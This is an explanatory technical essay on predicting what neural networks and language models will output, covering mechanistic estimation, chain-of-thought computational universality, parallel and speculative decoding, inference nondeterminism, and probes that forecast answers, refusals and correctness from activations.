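The random networks in the second phase of ARC's contest had about 17 million weights, yet their averages were easier to estimate mechanistically than those of the network with 432 weights. This is because the details of individual neurons mostly average out in wide random layers but matter in the smaller network.

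### Predicting accuracy from the weights alone

A cruder approach is to learn from many trained networks which features of the weights go with high accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained predictors to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights alone. A few simple statistics of the weights were enough to rank networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every network.

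The predictors could rank networks trained on a dataset the predictors had not seen, and Unterthiner and colleagues also tested them across architectures. A ranking shows which networks are more accurate, but not how accurate they are. Using the predictors also means assuming that new networks resemble the ones the predictors were trained on. A small change to the weights that makes a network fail on one rare input could leave its accuracy and the statistics the predictors use almost unchanged, so good predictions of accuracy are little evidence that the same approach would find rare failures.

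Newer methods that use only the weights, such as cumulant propagation and ARC's analysis of the ten-weight network, calculate the answer for a single network without needing a collection of similar ones. They still carry over poorly because each relies on a special property, such as very wide random layers or a very small number of cases.

### Obfuscated programs

The main objection to ARC's plan comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before, but no observer with a realistic amount of computing power can learn anything else about the original from the new code. They call this indistinguishability obfuscation. If someone rewrote the program with the three conditions this way, nobody could pick out the conditions, and estimating the probability might again take 10¹⁸ runs. A neural network can also carry out the rewritten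 program, so if these cryptographers are right, no practical method that reads only the finished weights can uncover the structure of every network.

This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that suitable advice exists. The original program, before anyone rewrote it, could serve as the advice. But someone must find the advice to use it, so ARC proposes collecting it during training. A second algorithm would follow every training step, including the random choices, and record structure as training adds it. ARC conjectures that this would take at most a fixed multiple of the computation used for training.

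Following a network's training can reveal things that the finished weights don't. Suppose a training procedure tries random weights until it finds a set whose average output is, by luck, unusually high. Nothing in those weights explains the high average, but an algorithm that followed the search would have a record that the procedure selected for it.

The reply doesn't help someone who receives a finished network and knows nothing about its training. Even for developers with full access, ARC has only a rough idea of what the advice should look like. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

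## Why long generations can have no general shortcut

Most of the estimates so far concern a single forward pass, which contains only a few thousand sequential steps. A long generation can contain many more, because each new token adds another pass. Gemma 3 1B has at most 4,490 steps per pass, so generating 10,000 tokens can take up to about 45 million steps.

### How writing tokens adds sequential steps

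Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* how a transformer can use these extra passes to evaluate a circuit one gate at a time. Take a small circuit that computes NOT x₁ and then feeds the result and x₂ into an AND gate. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate, and then 1 again, the output of the AND gate. Each token's position in the text determines which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the inputs, and the small network after it applies the gate.

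If a circuit contains a long enough chain of gates, a fixed number of layers can't reach the end of it in one pass. When the model writes out every value, each pass has to compute only one gate, because the earlier results are already in the text. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore compute any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, and polynomially many tokens are enough for every problem in P. (The construction allows different weights for each input length, and the vectors grow with the logarithm of that length.)

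The tokens have to carry intermediate results. In an earlier experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Very short chains of thought add little even if they carry results. If a chain has ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one whose tokens all match what the model would have written. This works whenever the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but a chain of 100 such tokens would require 2¹⁰⁰ parallel checks.

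Li and colleagues also trained transformers on the five-cup problem. Networks that wrote down the order of the cups after every instruction learned to solve it. In most cases, networks that had to answer immediately were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing one cup out of five. This was true even when training had shown them the same intermediate results, so they lacked the extra steps rather than information about the task.

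### One token for each step of a Turing machine

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a similar result for Turing machines in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. For any Turing machine, they constructed a transformer that simulates t steps by writing t tokens, plus a few more to print the output.

The transformer never writes out the machine's tape. Each token records only what changed in one step: the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction in which its head moved. To take the next step, the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head:

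1. Attention averages all the moves so far. If the head moved right, right, left and right, the average is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = ½, so after four moves the head is at position 2.
2. A second round of attention finds the most recent token from a time when the head was at that position, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote there.
3. The small network looks up the machine's rule for this symbol and state, and the model writes the result as the next token.

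The second step has to match positions that the transformer stores as averages over different numbers of tokens. Position 2 appears as 2/4 after four moves but as 2/10 after ten. The transformer stores each average with the reciprocal of the number of moves, as (2/4, 1/4) or (2/10, 1/10), and rescales the pair to a fixed length. Both pairs point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical.

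These transformers solve exactly the problems in P when they can generate polynomially many tokens. They can't solve more, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time. The proof assumes slightly nonstandard attention and normalization, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

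A Turing machine runs ordinary programs slowly because its head has to travel to every memory cell it needs. Imitating t steps of an ordinary program this way can take about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each group of tokens record a memory address and the new value stored there. This takes about t(log t)² tokens when the input is no longer than the computation. For a million steps, that is roughly 400 million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The result holds for three modified types of transformer, including one with an added recurrent layer.

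### Universal computation with random weights

These theorems concern weights that somebody designed. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (January 2026) that an existing model, Meta's Llama 4, can carry out any computation.

Their proof uses a Lag system, a very simple computer made up of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, appends one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine. To prove that Llama 4 is universal, they therefore only had to find one system prompt with which the model applies all the rules correctly, and check each rule. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally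 Universal*, had done the same for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so Lewandowski and colleagues left the network's weights random and trained a codebook instead. The codebook translates the 249 symbols into inputs and outputs for which the network applies every rule correctly. This worked for several architectures once the network was large enough. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not give it its computational power.

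In this proof, the network serves only as a lookup table with 1,857 entries. It takes two symbols at a time as input, and the growing string provides all the memory. A surrounding program has to feed the string to the model from the beginning and add the output at the end, whereas ordinary decoding continues from the most recent tokens and drops the oldest when the context is full. Anyone with the proof's list of rules can also predict the output with far less computation, by replacing each forward pass, which takes tens of billions of operations in Llama 4, with a single lookup.

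### The argument for irreducibility

Together with the time hierarchy theorem, these results give an argument that some long generations have no large shortcut:

1. For a given time limit t, there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in about t steps but that no program can solve for every input in much less.
2. A single transformer can run any program that its prompt describes, and it writes about t log t tokens to carry out t steps.
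3. Turning an input to the problem into a prompt takes little work, since we only have to put the input after the text of the program.
4. A method that predicted the transformer's answer to every such prompt in much less than t steps would therefore solve the problem in much less than t steps, which contradicts premise 1.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved Premise 2 in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They designed a small programming language with two tapes and seven kinds of instruction, such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump to another instruction if the current cell is 0". The prompt lists the program's instructions, and the transformer carries them out one after another.

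The argument loses some logarithmic factors, so the work it shows to be unavoidable grows slightly more slowly than the number of tokens. The argument also extends to ordinary computers, which might run a predictor faster than the Turing machines in the premises. The hierarchy theorem has a version for computers with random access to memory, and in that version the 2026 construction by Li and colleagues can replace premise 2.

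This argument is in some ways stronger than the results about single passes. It doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as the 3-OV Hypothesis, and it rules out fast prediction of a single yes-or-no answer as well as of the exact wording. Studying the weights in advance doesn't help. The transformer stays the same as the prompts get longer, so anything a person learned about its weights could be built into the predicting program, and the theorem covers all programs.

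A similar argument applies to serial depth. Since polynomially long generations can solve every problem in P, a method that predicted all of them in very few sequential steps would show that P and NC are equal. This version does depend on the conjecture that they differ, and it rules out only drastic reductions in depth.

But this argument is about the worst case. Any fast predictor must fail on some prompts, though not necessarily on ordinary ones. If someone asks a model to count to a million, the generation is very long, but anyone can say how it should end.

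### The cost of the task and the cost of the network

The argument gives the minimum work for the task that the prompt describes, but the network usually does far more. Because of attention, the number of operations needed to write t tokens grows as t². Merrill and Sabharwal use this to prove that an ordinary program can reproduce t tokens in about t² steps. But if the tokens imitate a Turing machine, we can run the machine directly in t steps. For a million tokens, that is a million steps instead of about 500 billion comparisons in every attention head. The hierarchy theorem does not rule out any of this reduction.

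A calculator is a more familiar example. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, to write out long multiplication. To multiply 5847 by 2, the model is supposed to write that the first digit from the right is 7, that 7 × 2 is 14, that it writes down 4 and carries 1, and so on until it reaches 11694. The answer is several hundred tokens long, and each token takes about 6 billion operations, so the total is more than a trillion, while a processor can multiply the two numbers with one instruction. Because the steps follow a fixed template, a short program could also predict the exact wording.

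Sometimes the task has a shortcut that the model doesn't use. In one 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, the network starts with a number r and squares it n times, writing down the remainder after dividing by a prime p each time. The last remainder is that of r raised to the power 2ⁿ. The remainders of successive powers of r repeat every p − 1 powers, provided that p does not divide r, so we can first replace 2ⁿ with its remainder after dividing by p − 1. For r = 3, p = 7 and n = 10, the remainder of 1,024 after dividing by 6 is 4, and 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4 after dividing by 7, the same answer as squaring ten times. Repeated squaring finds the remainder of 2ⁿ in about log n steps, or a few dozen steps for a million squarings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't quite meet the conditions under which the problem is believed to be hard. Cryptographers instead divide by a product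 of two secret primes, which blocks this shortcut for anyone who doesn't know them.

A calculator predicts a model's answer to a multiplication problem only when the model gets it right, so if the model is right 95 percent of the time, the calculator's prediction is too. We need information about the network itself to predict which answers will be wrong and what the model will give instead. We can infer little from the hierarchy theorem about how much work that takes in an ordinary case.

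### Whether the model ever stops

If a model may keep writing forever, no algorithm can tell for every prompt whether it will stop. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues can run any program, so such an algorithm would also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, also lists transformers whose attention picks out a single token as able to run any program. For recurrent language models with exact fractions as weights, no algorithm can always tell whether two models are equivalent or find a model's most probable text, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023).

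The question becomes decidable if the context is finite. Suppose that a model has 50,000 possible tokens and always picks the most probable next one based on only the last 100,000. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷, possible contexts. If the model writes more tokens than that, some context must have occurred twice, and from then on the model repeats itself forever. We can therefore find out whether it stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a context. In the worst case, this would still take far too much computation to be practical. If the provider also sets a maximum length, the model certainly stops, and the only uncertainty is what it writes before then.

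A model that samples tokens at random will eventually stop with probability 1 if the token that ends the text always has a probability above zero. This is because there are only finitely many contexts, so the probability of stopping never falls below some fixed positive number. The usual formula gives every token a probability above zero, but rounding, or a rule that discards unlikely tokens, can set the end token's probability to zero.

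In the Lag system that Llama 4 imitates, each step deletes one symbol, and 14 of the 1,857 rules append two. Those 14 rules let the string grow, which makes unlimited memory and undecidability possible even though the model reads only two symbols at a time. If every rule appended only one symbol, the string would never grow. Schuurmans and colleagues show that such a system can still imitate any Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input, but whether the system stops is decidable.

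### Computing sequential steps in parallel

Even if nobody can avoid the work of a long generation, a model might be able to do the steps at the same time. Jacobi decoding starts with a guess for every token in a block. In one forward pass, the model computes the most probable token at every position, given the current guesses before it. These tokens become the new guesses, and the process repeats until nothing changes. The first token is correct after one pass, the second after at most two, and so on. A block of n tokens therefore takes at most n passes, and the result is exactly what the model would have written one token at a time.

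How much time this saves depends on how long a wrong guess keeps causing errors. Suppose a model reports the state of the lamp from the first section after each of the digits 1, 1, 0 and 1. The correct report is 1001, where 1 means on. Starting from the guess 0000, successive passes give 1101, 1011, 1000 and 1001. Each pass settles only one more digit of the report, because a wrong state always makes the next state wrong. If the first 1 instead turns the lamp on permanently, the correct report is 1111, and the passes give 1101 and then 1111. In this case the lamp is on after any 1, whatever the guess for the previous state was, so errors soon disappear.

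Jacobi decoding gives no speedup on the original lamp, even though combining the digits in pairs would sharply reduce the number of rounds. If Jacobi decoding also fails to speed up the generation of a text, that is therefore only weak evidence that no parallel method exists.

*XPress* (2026) notes that Jacobi decoding rarely settles more than one token per pass with ordinary language models. In *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing*, Hu, Kou and colleagues (2025) measured almost no speedup for two models with 7 billion weights. They then trained the models on the models' own intermediate guesses, to teach them to predict later tokens correctly even when some earlier ones were still wrong. Speeds in the table are relative to ordinary decoding.

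| Test | Speed before training | Speed after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.97× | 3.86× | 87.8% → 83.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.98× | 2.57× | 74.3% → 70.4% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.02× | 3.50× | 92.4% → 91.4% |
| MATH (competition math) | 0.99× | 3.65× | 77.0% → 77.4% |

Training thus made some of the sequential steps unnecessary, but a fully parallel method would reduce them by much more than a factor of four. The faster models also differ from the originals, as the changes in accuracy show, so they don't predict exactly what the originals would write. The total work also goes up, since each pass on HumanEval processes a block of up to 128 tokens and settles about four of them.

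*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) explains when guessing and correcting works for systems whose state is a list of numbers, such as recurrent networks and physical simulations. It analyzes DEER, a method Yi Heng Lim and colleagues published in 2024. DEER also starts with a guess for the whole trajectory. It then replaces each update with a linear approximation near the current guess. Linear updates can be combined in pairs, so computing all T of them takes only about log T sequential steps. The result becomes the next guess.

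The number of rounds depends on the system's Lyapunov exponent λ. Two trajectories that start a small distance apart are about e^(λt) times as far apart after time t. If λ is negative, small errors shrink, and Gonzalez and colleagues proved that the whole computation can take time proportional to (log T)². If λ is positive, the system is chaotic and the method becomes very slow. The method uses violations of the rule to improve its guess, but a trajectory with a tiny error in its first step can follow the rule exactly at every later step and still end up far from the truth, which leaves almost no violations to use.

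Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. For each one they also built an observer, a second system that receives some measurements of the first and reconstructs its full state. The measurements keep correcting the observer, so it forgets its errors. These are four of the nine:

| System | λ | Rounds needed | λ of observer | Rounds for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
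| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| Nosé–Hoover thermostat | 0.02 | 29,765 | −0.13 | 3 |

For the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere, the method needed as many rounds as there are steps. The observer needed only three, but it isn't a shortcut for the Lorenz system, because somebody has to run that system to get the measurements. The exponent λ doesn't fully determine the number of rounds, since Chua's circuit and the thermostat have the same λ but needed very different numbers. A system can also be unstable in places and still have a slightly negative λ overall. This was true of a simulated particle that moved between two stable regions, and its number of rounds grew more slowly than the number of steps.

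In a family of recurrent networks, the number of rounds rose sharply as λ crossed from negative to positive. On an H100 AI processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than running the network step by step when λ was negative, and about ten times slower when it was positive. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports that the number of rounds depends on λ in a similar way for other methods that correct a guessed trajectory.

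These results do not cover every possible shortcut. Repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1−x) is chaotic (λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69), so guessing and correcting should work badly, but the closed formula gives the result directly. The theory also assumes that a small change in the state has a small immediate effect. This assumption fails when a model chooses a token, because a small change in the probabilities usually has no effect but occasionally changes the token and everything that follows.

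But developers can design networks to have a negative λ. Federico Danieli and colleagues used DEER to train a recurrent language model with 7 billion weights, and limited the size of the weights to keep the system stable. DEER can process the tokens in parallel during training because the whole text is already known. When the trained model generates text, each new token still depends on the one before it.

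## Predicting what a model will write before it has written it

The worst-case argument in the previous section does not show how well a predictor that uses little compute can do on ordinary prompts. That depends largely on whether it must predict the exact text or only broad features, such as the final answer, the approximate length, or whether the model refuses.

Suppose a predictor gets each new token right with probability 0.9, as long as all its earlier tokens were right. Its chance of getting the next 100 tokens all right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. With a probability of 0.99 per token, it gets all 100 right about 37 percent of the time, but it gets 1,000 right only about 4 times in 100,000. To have an even chance of getting 1,000 right, it can be wrong about only one token in 1,400. Many mismatches are harmless, such as "big" in place of "large", so a predictor that almost never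 gives the exact text may still get the gist right.

### Repeated runs of the same model

Running an exact copy of a model often fails to reproduce its text, even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the output repeatable because the program always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different replies when it was run 1,000 times at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common reply appeared 78 times, so someone who used one run to predict the exact text of the next would be right less than 8 percent of the time.

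The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference changes the exact text but hardly changes the gist.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server usually processes several people's requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each one. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the text may then change.

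These calculations are deterministic, so the server would produce the same text again if it received exactly the same requests together. But a user can't see anyone else's requests. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

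*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar differences across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and number of requests. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated them. Models that write a long chain of thought are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. But changing the number of requests often has no effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which the smaller Qwen3-8B processed one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The text changed in only one of the four, starting at the 58th token.

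An exact prediction can therefore fail even if the predictor does all of the model's computation. The predictor lacks information about the server, much as a forecaster of a chaotic system lacks the exact starting conditions.

### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using predictions that take little compute. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single forward pass, which is possible because they are already available as input. As *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains, the large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects. It then supplies the next token itself.

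The checking rule ensures that the draft model does not affect the probability of any text. Let p be the probability that the large model gives a drafted token, and d the probability that the draft model gives it. Under the rule in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), the large model accepts the token with probability p/d, or always if p is larger than d. After a rejection, it chooses among the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the draft model does.

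Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A drafted "cat" is accepted half the time, so "cat" appears with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A drafted "dog" is always accepted, and every rejected "cat" becomes "dog", so "dog" appears with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. These are exactly the large model's probabilities. The large model accepts 70 percent of the drafts here, and would accept more if the two models agreed more closely. The acceptance rate is therefore a rough measure of how much of a text a smaller model can predict.

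In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA compares three models, each with a small built-in drafting component. The prompts come from *SPEED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 11 categories of text from 24 datasets. Each model's component drafted seven tokens at a time, and the table gives the average number of tokens accepted per check.

| Type of text | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Next | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
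| Coding | 2.99 | 4.32 | 3.78 |
| Multilingual | 2.83 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Math | 2.98 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| Summarization | 2.59 | 3.06 | 3.48 |
| Writing | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.99 |
| Roleplay | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.82 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 2.70 | 3.33 | 3.45 |

Code and math are easier to predict than fiction and roleplay, where many continuations are about equally good. Results for other recent models are similar. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 2.76 tokens per check for GLM-5 and 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on a private set of prompts.

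*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that on plain text, the large model typically accepted the first drafted token in 74.3 percent of checks and the second in 62.8 percent. The second token can be accepted only if the first is, so after accepting the first, the model accepted the second about 85 percent of the time. The rate rises because an accepted token is a sign of an easy passage. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) also notes that checks reach the later positions in a draft mostly when the tokens are easy. Even at a steady 85 percent, 100 acceptances in a row would happen about once in 11 million attempts.

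*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found that acceptance did not fall as long chains of thought grew longer when the draft model was an independent small model. But a draft model always reads the true text up to the current point. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that the next few tokens are easy to predict from the text before them, and it is little evidence about whether anyone could predict what the model will write a thousand tokens later.

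Speculative decoding also doesn't reduce the large model's work, because the large model still processes every token it keeps, as well as the ones it rejects. With seven drafted tokens and three or four accepted, it processes roughly twice as many tokens as it keeps. The method saves sequential steps because one pass replaces several, although *Beneath the Tokens* found that the speedup was smaller than the number of tokens per check. Built-in drafting components like Nemotron's also start from the large model's own activations, so they can't predict anything until the large model has run.

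### Forecasts from the prompt

Someone who needs only the gist of the output can stop the large model much earlier and use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the gist from the model's internal activations. To train the probe, researchers record the activations while the model processes many prompts, along with the text it then writes.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before each answer, and tested whether probes could predict the answer before the model wrote either. The probes read the 18th of the model's 32 layers at the last token of the prompt. Their forecasts were unreliable on some datasets, so Ashok and May used separate examples to set a confidence threshold above which at least 90 percent of forecasts were right. They used a forecast above the threshold in place of the model's reply. Otherwise,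 the model wrote its reply as usual. Over 27 datasets, with tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of a text, this reduced forward passes by 65 percent on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The same method can forecast refusals. Ashok and May told the model to refuse malicious requests and gave it a mixture of malicious and harmless ones. The probe was confident enough to make a forecast for 83 percent of the requests, and about 90 percent of its forecasts were right. The probe was less useful when the model had to decide whether a question was answerable. In that task, it made forecasts for 44 percent of the prompts in one dataset and 15 percent in another.

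A classifier that reads only the prompt might also predict many refusals, since malicious requests are often recognizable from their wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compared probes with such classifiers. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a model would refuse or make up an answer, but at most about 3 points more accurate at predicting whether an answer would be correct, which is within the noise. The paper's explanation is that the network itself computes whether to refuse, so its activations must contain that information. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the network may not contain.

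Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success predicting whether a model would answer correctly. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of trivia questions that it went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference. This difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction.

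The table compares the probe with two simpler methods. One, an assessor, is a classifier trained on the same trivia results, but its only input is a numerical summary of the question's wording from a separate model. The other method asks the model answering the question how confident it is. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

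| Questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor, which doesn't run the model, does slightly better than the probe on trivia, so for familiar questions the wording is enough to make the prediction. The probe is clearly better on most other kinds of question. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, is an exception on simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835.

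None of the methods does much better than guessing on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. This is partly because the direction learned from trivia doesn't carry over to math. Probes trained on each dataset separately gave decent results on that dataset, so the activations contain some information about success at math, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

Ashok and May also tried to forecast wrong answers, but their probes did little better than guessing. They used multiple-choice questions, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided because a model can get them right by luck. This difference in format may explain part of the disagreement.

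Probes can also forecast the shape and content of a reply. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mostly studied models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their probes used the prompt's activations to forecast the reply's length, the number of steps in a math solution, and which animal the model would introduce into a story. The forecasts were less accurate on a new dataset for the same task, but still better than guessing. When they applied some of the probes partway through a reply, accuracy fell in the middle and rose toward the end. They interpret this as a shift from overall planning to local word choice, but the fall could also have occurred because they trained these probes only on activations from the prompt.

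*How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a probe to estimate the remaining length at every point in a reply. The estimate jumps up when the model writes a word such as "Wait" and starts to reconsider. This suggests that the activations just before that word did not fully reveal that the model would reconsider.

### Forecasts during the chain of thought

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed such forecasts through the chains of thought of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways of finding the final answer early:

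1. A probe reads the activations for all the text so far.
2. The researchers cut off the chain of thought and make the model answer immediately.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports an answer if the text indicates one.

The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All have four options, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

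On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 began with at least 90 percent confidence in one answer and never fell below that. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the models reasoned.

For many of the easier questions, then, there is a large shortcut to the final answer, though predicting the exact chain of thought would be very hard. These methods found no comparable shortcut for the harder questions. Which questions are hard also depends on the model. With a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion weights, the probe started near chance even on MMLU, and most of its improvement came in the second half of the reasoning.

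This pattern is unsurprising because a forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. If an answer needs more steps than that, such as the final order of the five cups after a long list of instructions, the activations can't contain it until the model has written some of its reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe's forecast as the answer once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. With DeepSeek-R1 and a threshold of 95 percent, this kept 97 percent of the original accuracy on MMLU and used 68 percent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80 percent, it kept 97 percent of the accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and used half as many tokens. These results measure whether the forecast is correct, which is not quite the same as whether it matches the answer the model would have given.

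A confident forecast can still be wrong. On a question about the output of a Python 3 program, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2 rose to 90 percent. At the 38th step, the model wrote about a difference between the two versions, and the forecast changed.

It is also unclear what some of these probes detect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model names a possible answer, its activations must contain that name, whether or not it is the final answer. In tests on two model families, probes identified the name about to appear far more accurately than the eventual answer. The probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. The paper also reports a combination of model and task for which the final answer was easier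 to read. This objection applies mainly to probes used partway through the reasoning, because a model that has only read the prompt is usually not about to name an answer.

Experiments that change a model's activations also suggest that some answers are largely settled before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted answers from activations before the reasoning began, then pushed the activations toward a different answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a review of this research, describes probes with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks and interventions that changed more than half of the answers. But the interventions may have worked partly by making a particular final token more likely, without changing an answer settled earlier.

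Methods that use only the visible text can sometimes predict as well as a probe of the model's activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.118 higher than the 0.641 scored by a simple classifier based on word frequencies, but it did not beat every text-only method.

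### What probes save and when they fail

Predicting the reply from the prompt saves more computation when the reply is long. For a 200-token prompt and a 2,000-token reply, stopping after the prompt avoids about 91 percent of the work, if we ignore attention, and replaces about 2,000 sequential passes with one. A probe on the 18th of 32 layers needs a little more than half of that pass. If the reply would be a single token, the probe saves less than half a pass.

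This method avoids generating the full response, but it still requires running part of the network on every prompt. The assessor doesn't run the network at all, and as a result its forecasts were much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

Probes read a network's activations, but they also depend on past behavior. They don't give a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense, because their predictions rely on untried inputs behaving like tried ones. The 90 percent guarantee in Ashok and May's method holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the examples used to set the threshold. When Ashok and May tested probes for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks on datasets that hadn't been used to train or calibrate them, the number of forward passes fell by 81 percent, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy had risen slightly on familiar data. The method should have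 let the model write its own answer more often when the questions were unfamiliar, but it did so less often.

Longer replies were also harder to forecast, although the correlation was weak. Probes seem to work better on larger models. Ashok and May's probes were consistently more accurate on Llama 3 70B than on versions with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

### Whether models can predict their own replies

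A model might be able to report what it would write, without anyone training a probe. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple properties of a hypothetical reply, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common response. After training on its own past behavior, it was right 49.4 percent of the time on new datasets.

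Binder and colleagues then trained two models, Llama 3.1 70B itself and the generally stronger GPT-4o, to predict Llama's behavior using the same number of examples. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate. The researchers concluded that Llama had access to information about itself that its behavior doesn't reveal to others. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but attributes it to each model's own learned concepts. It finds no evidence in these tests that models are aware of how they process information.

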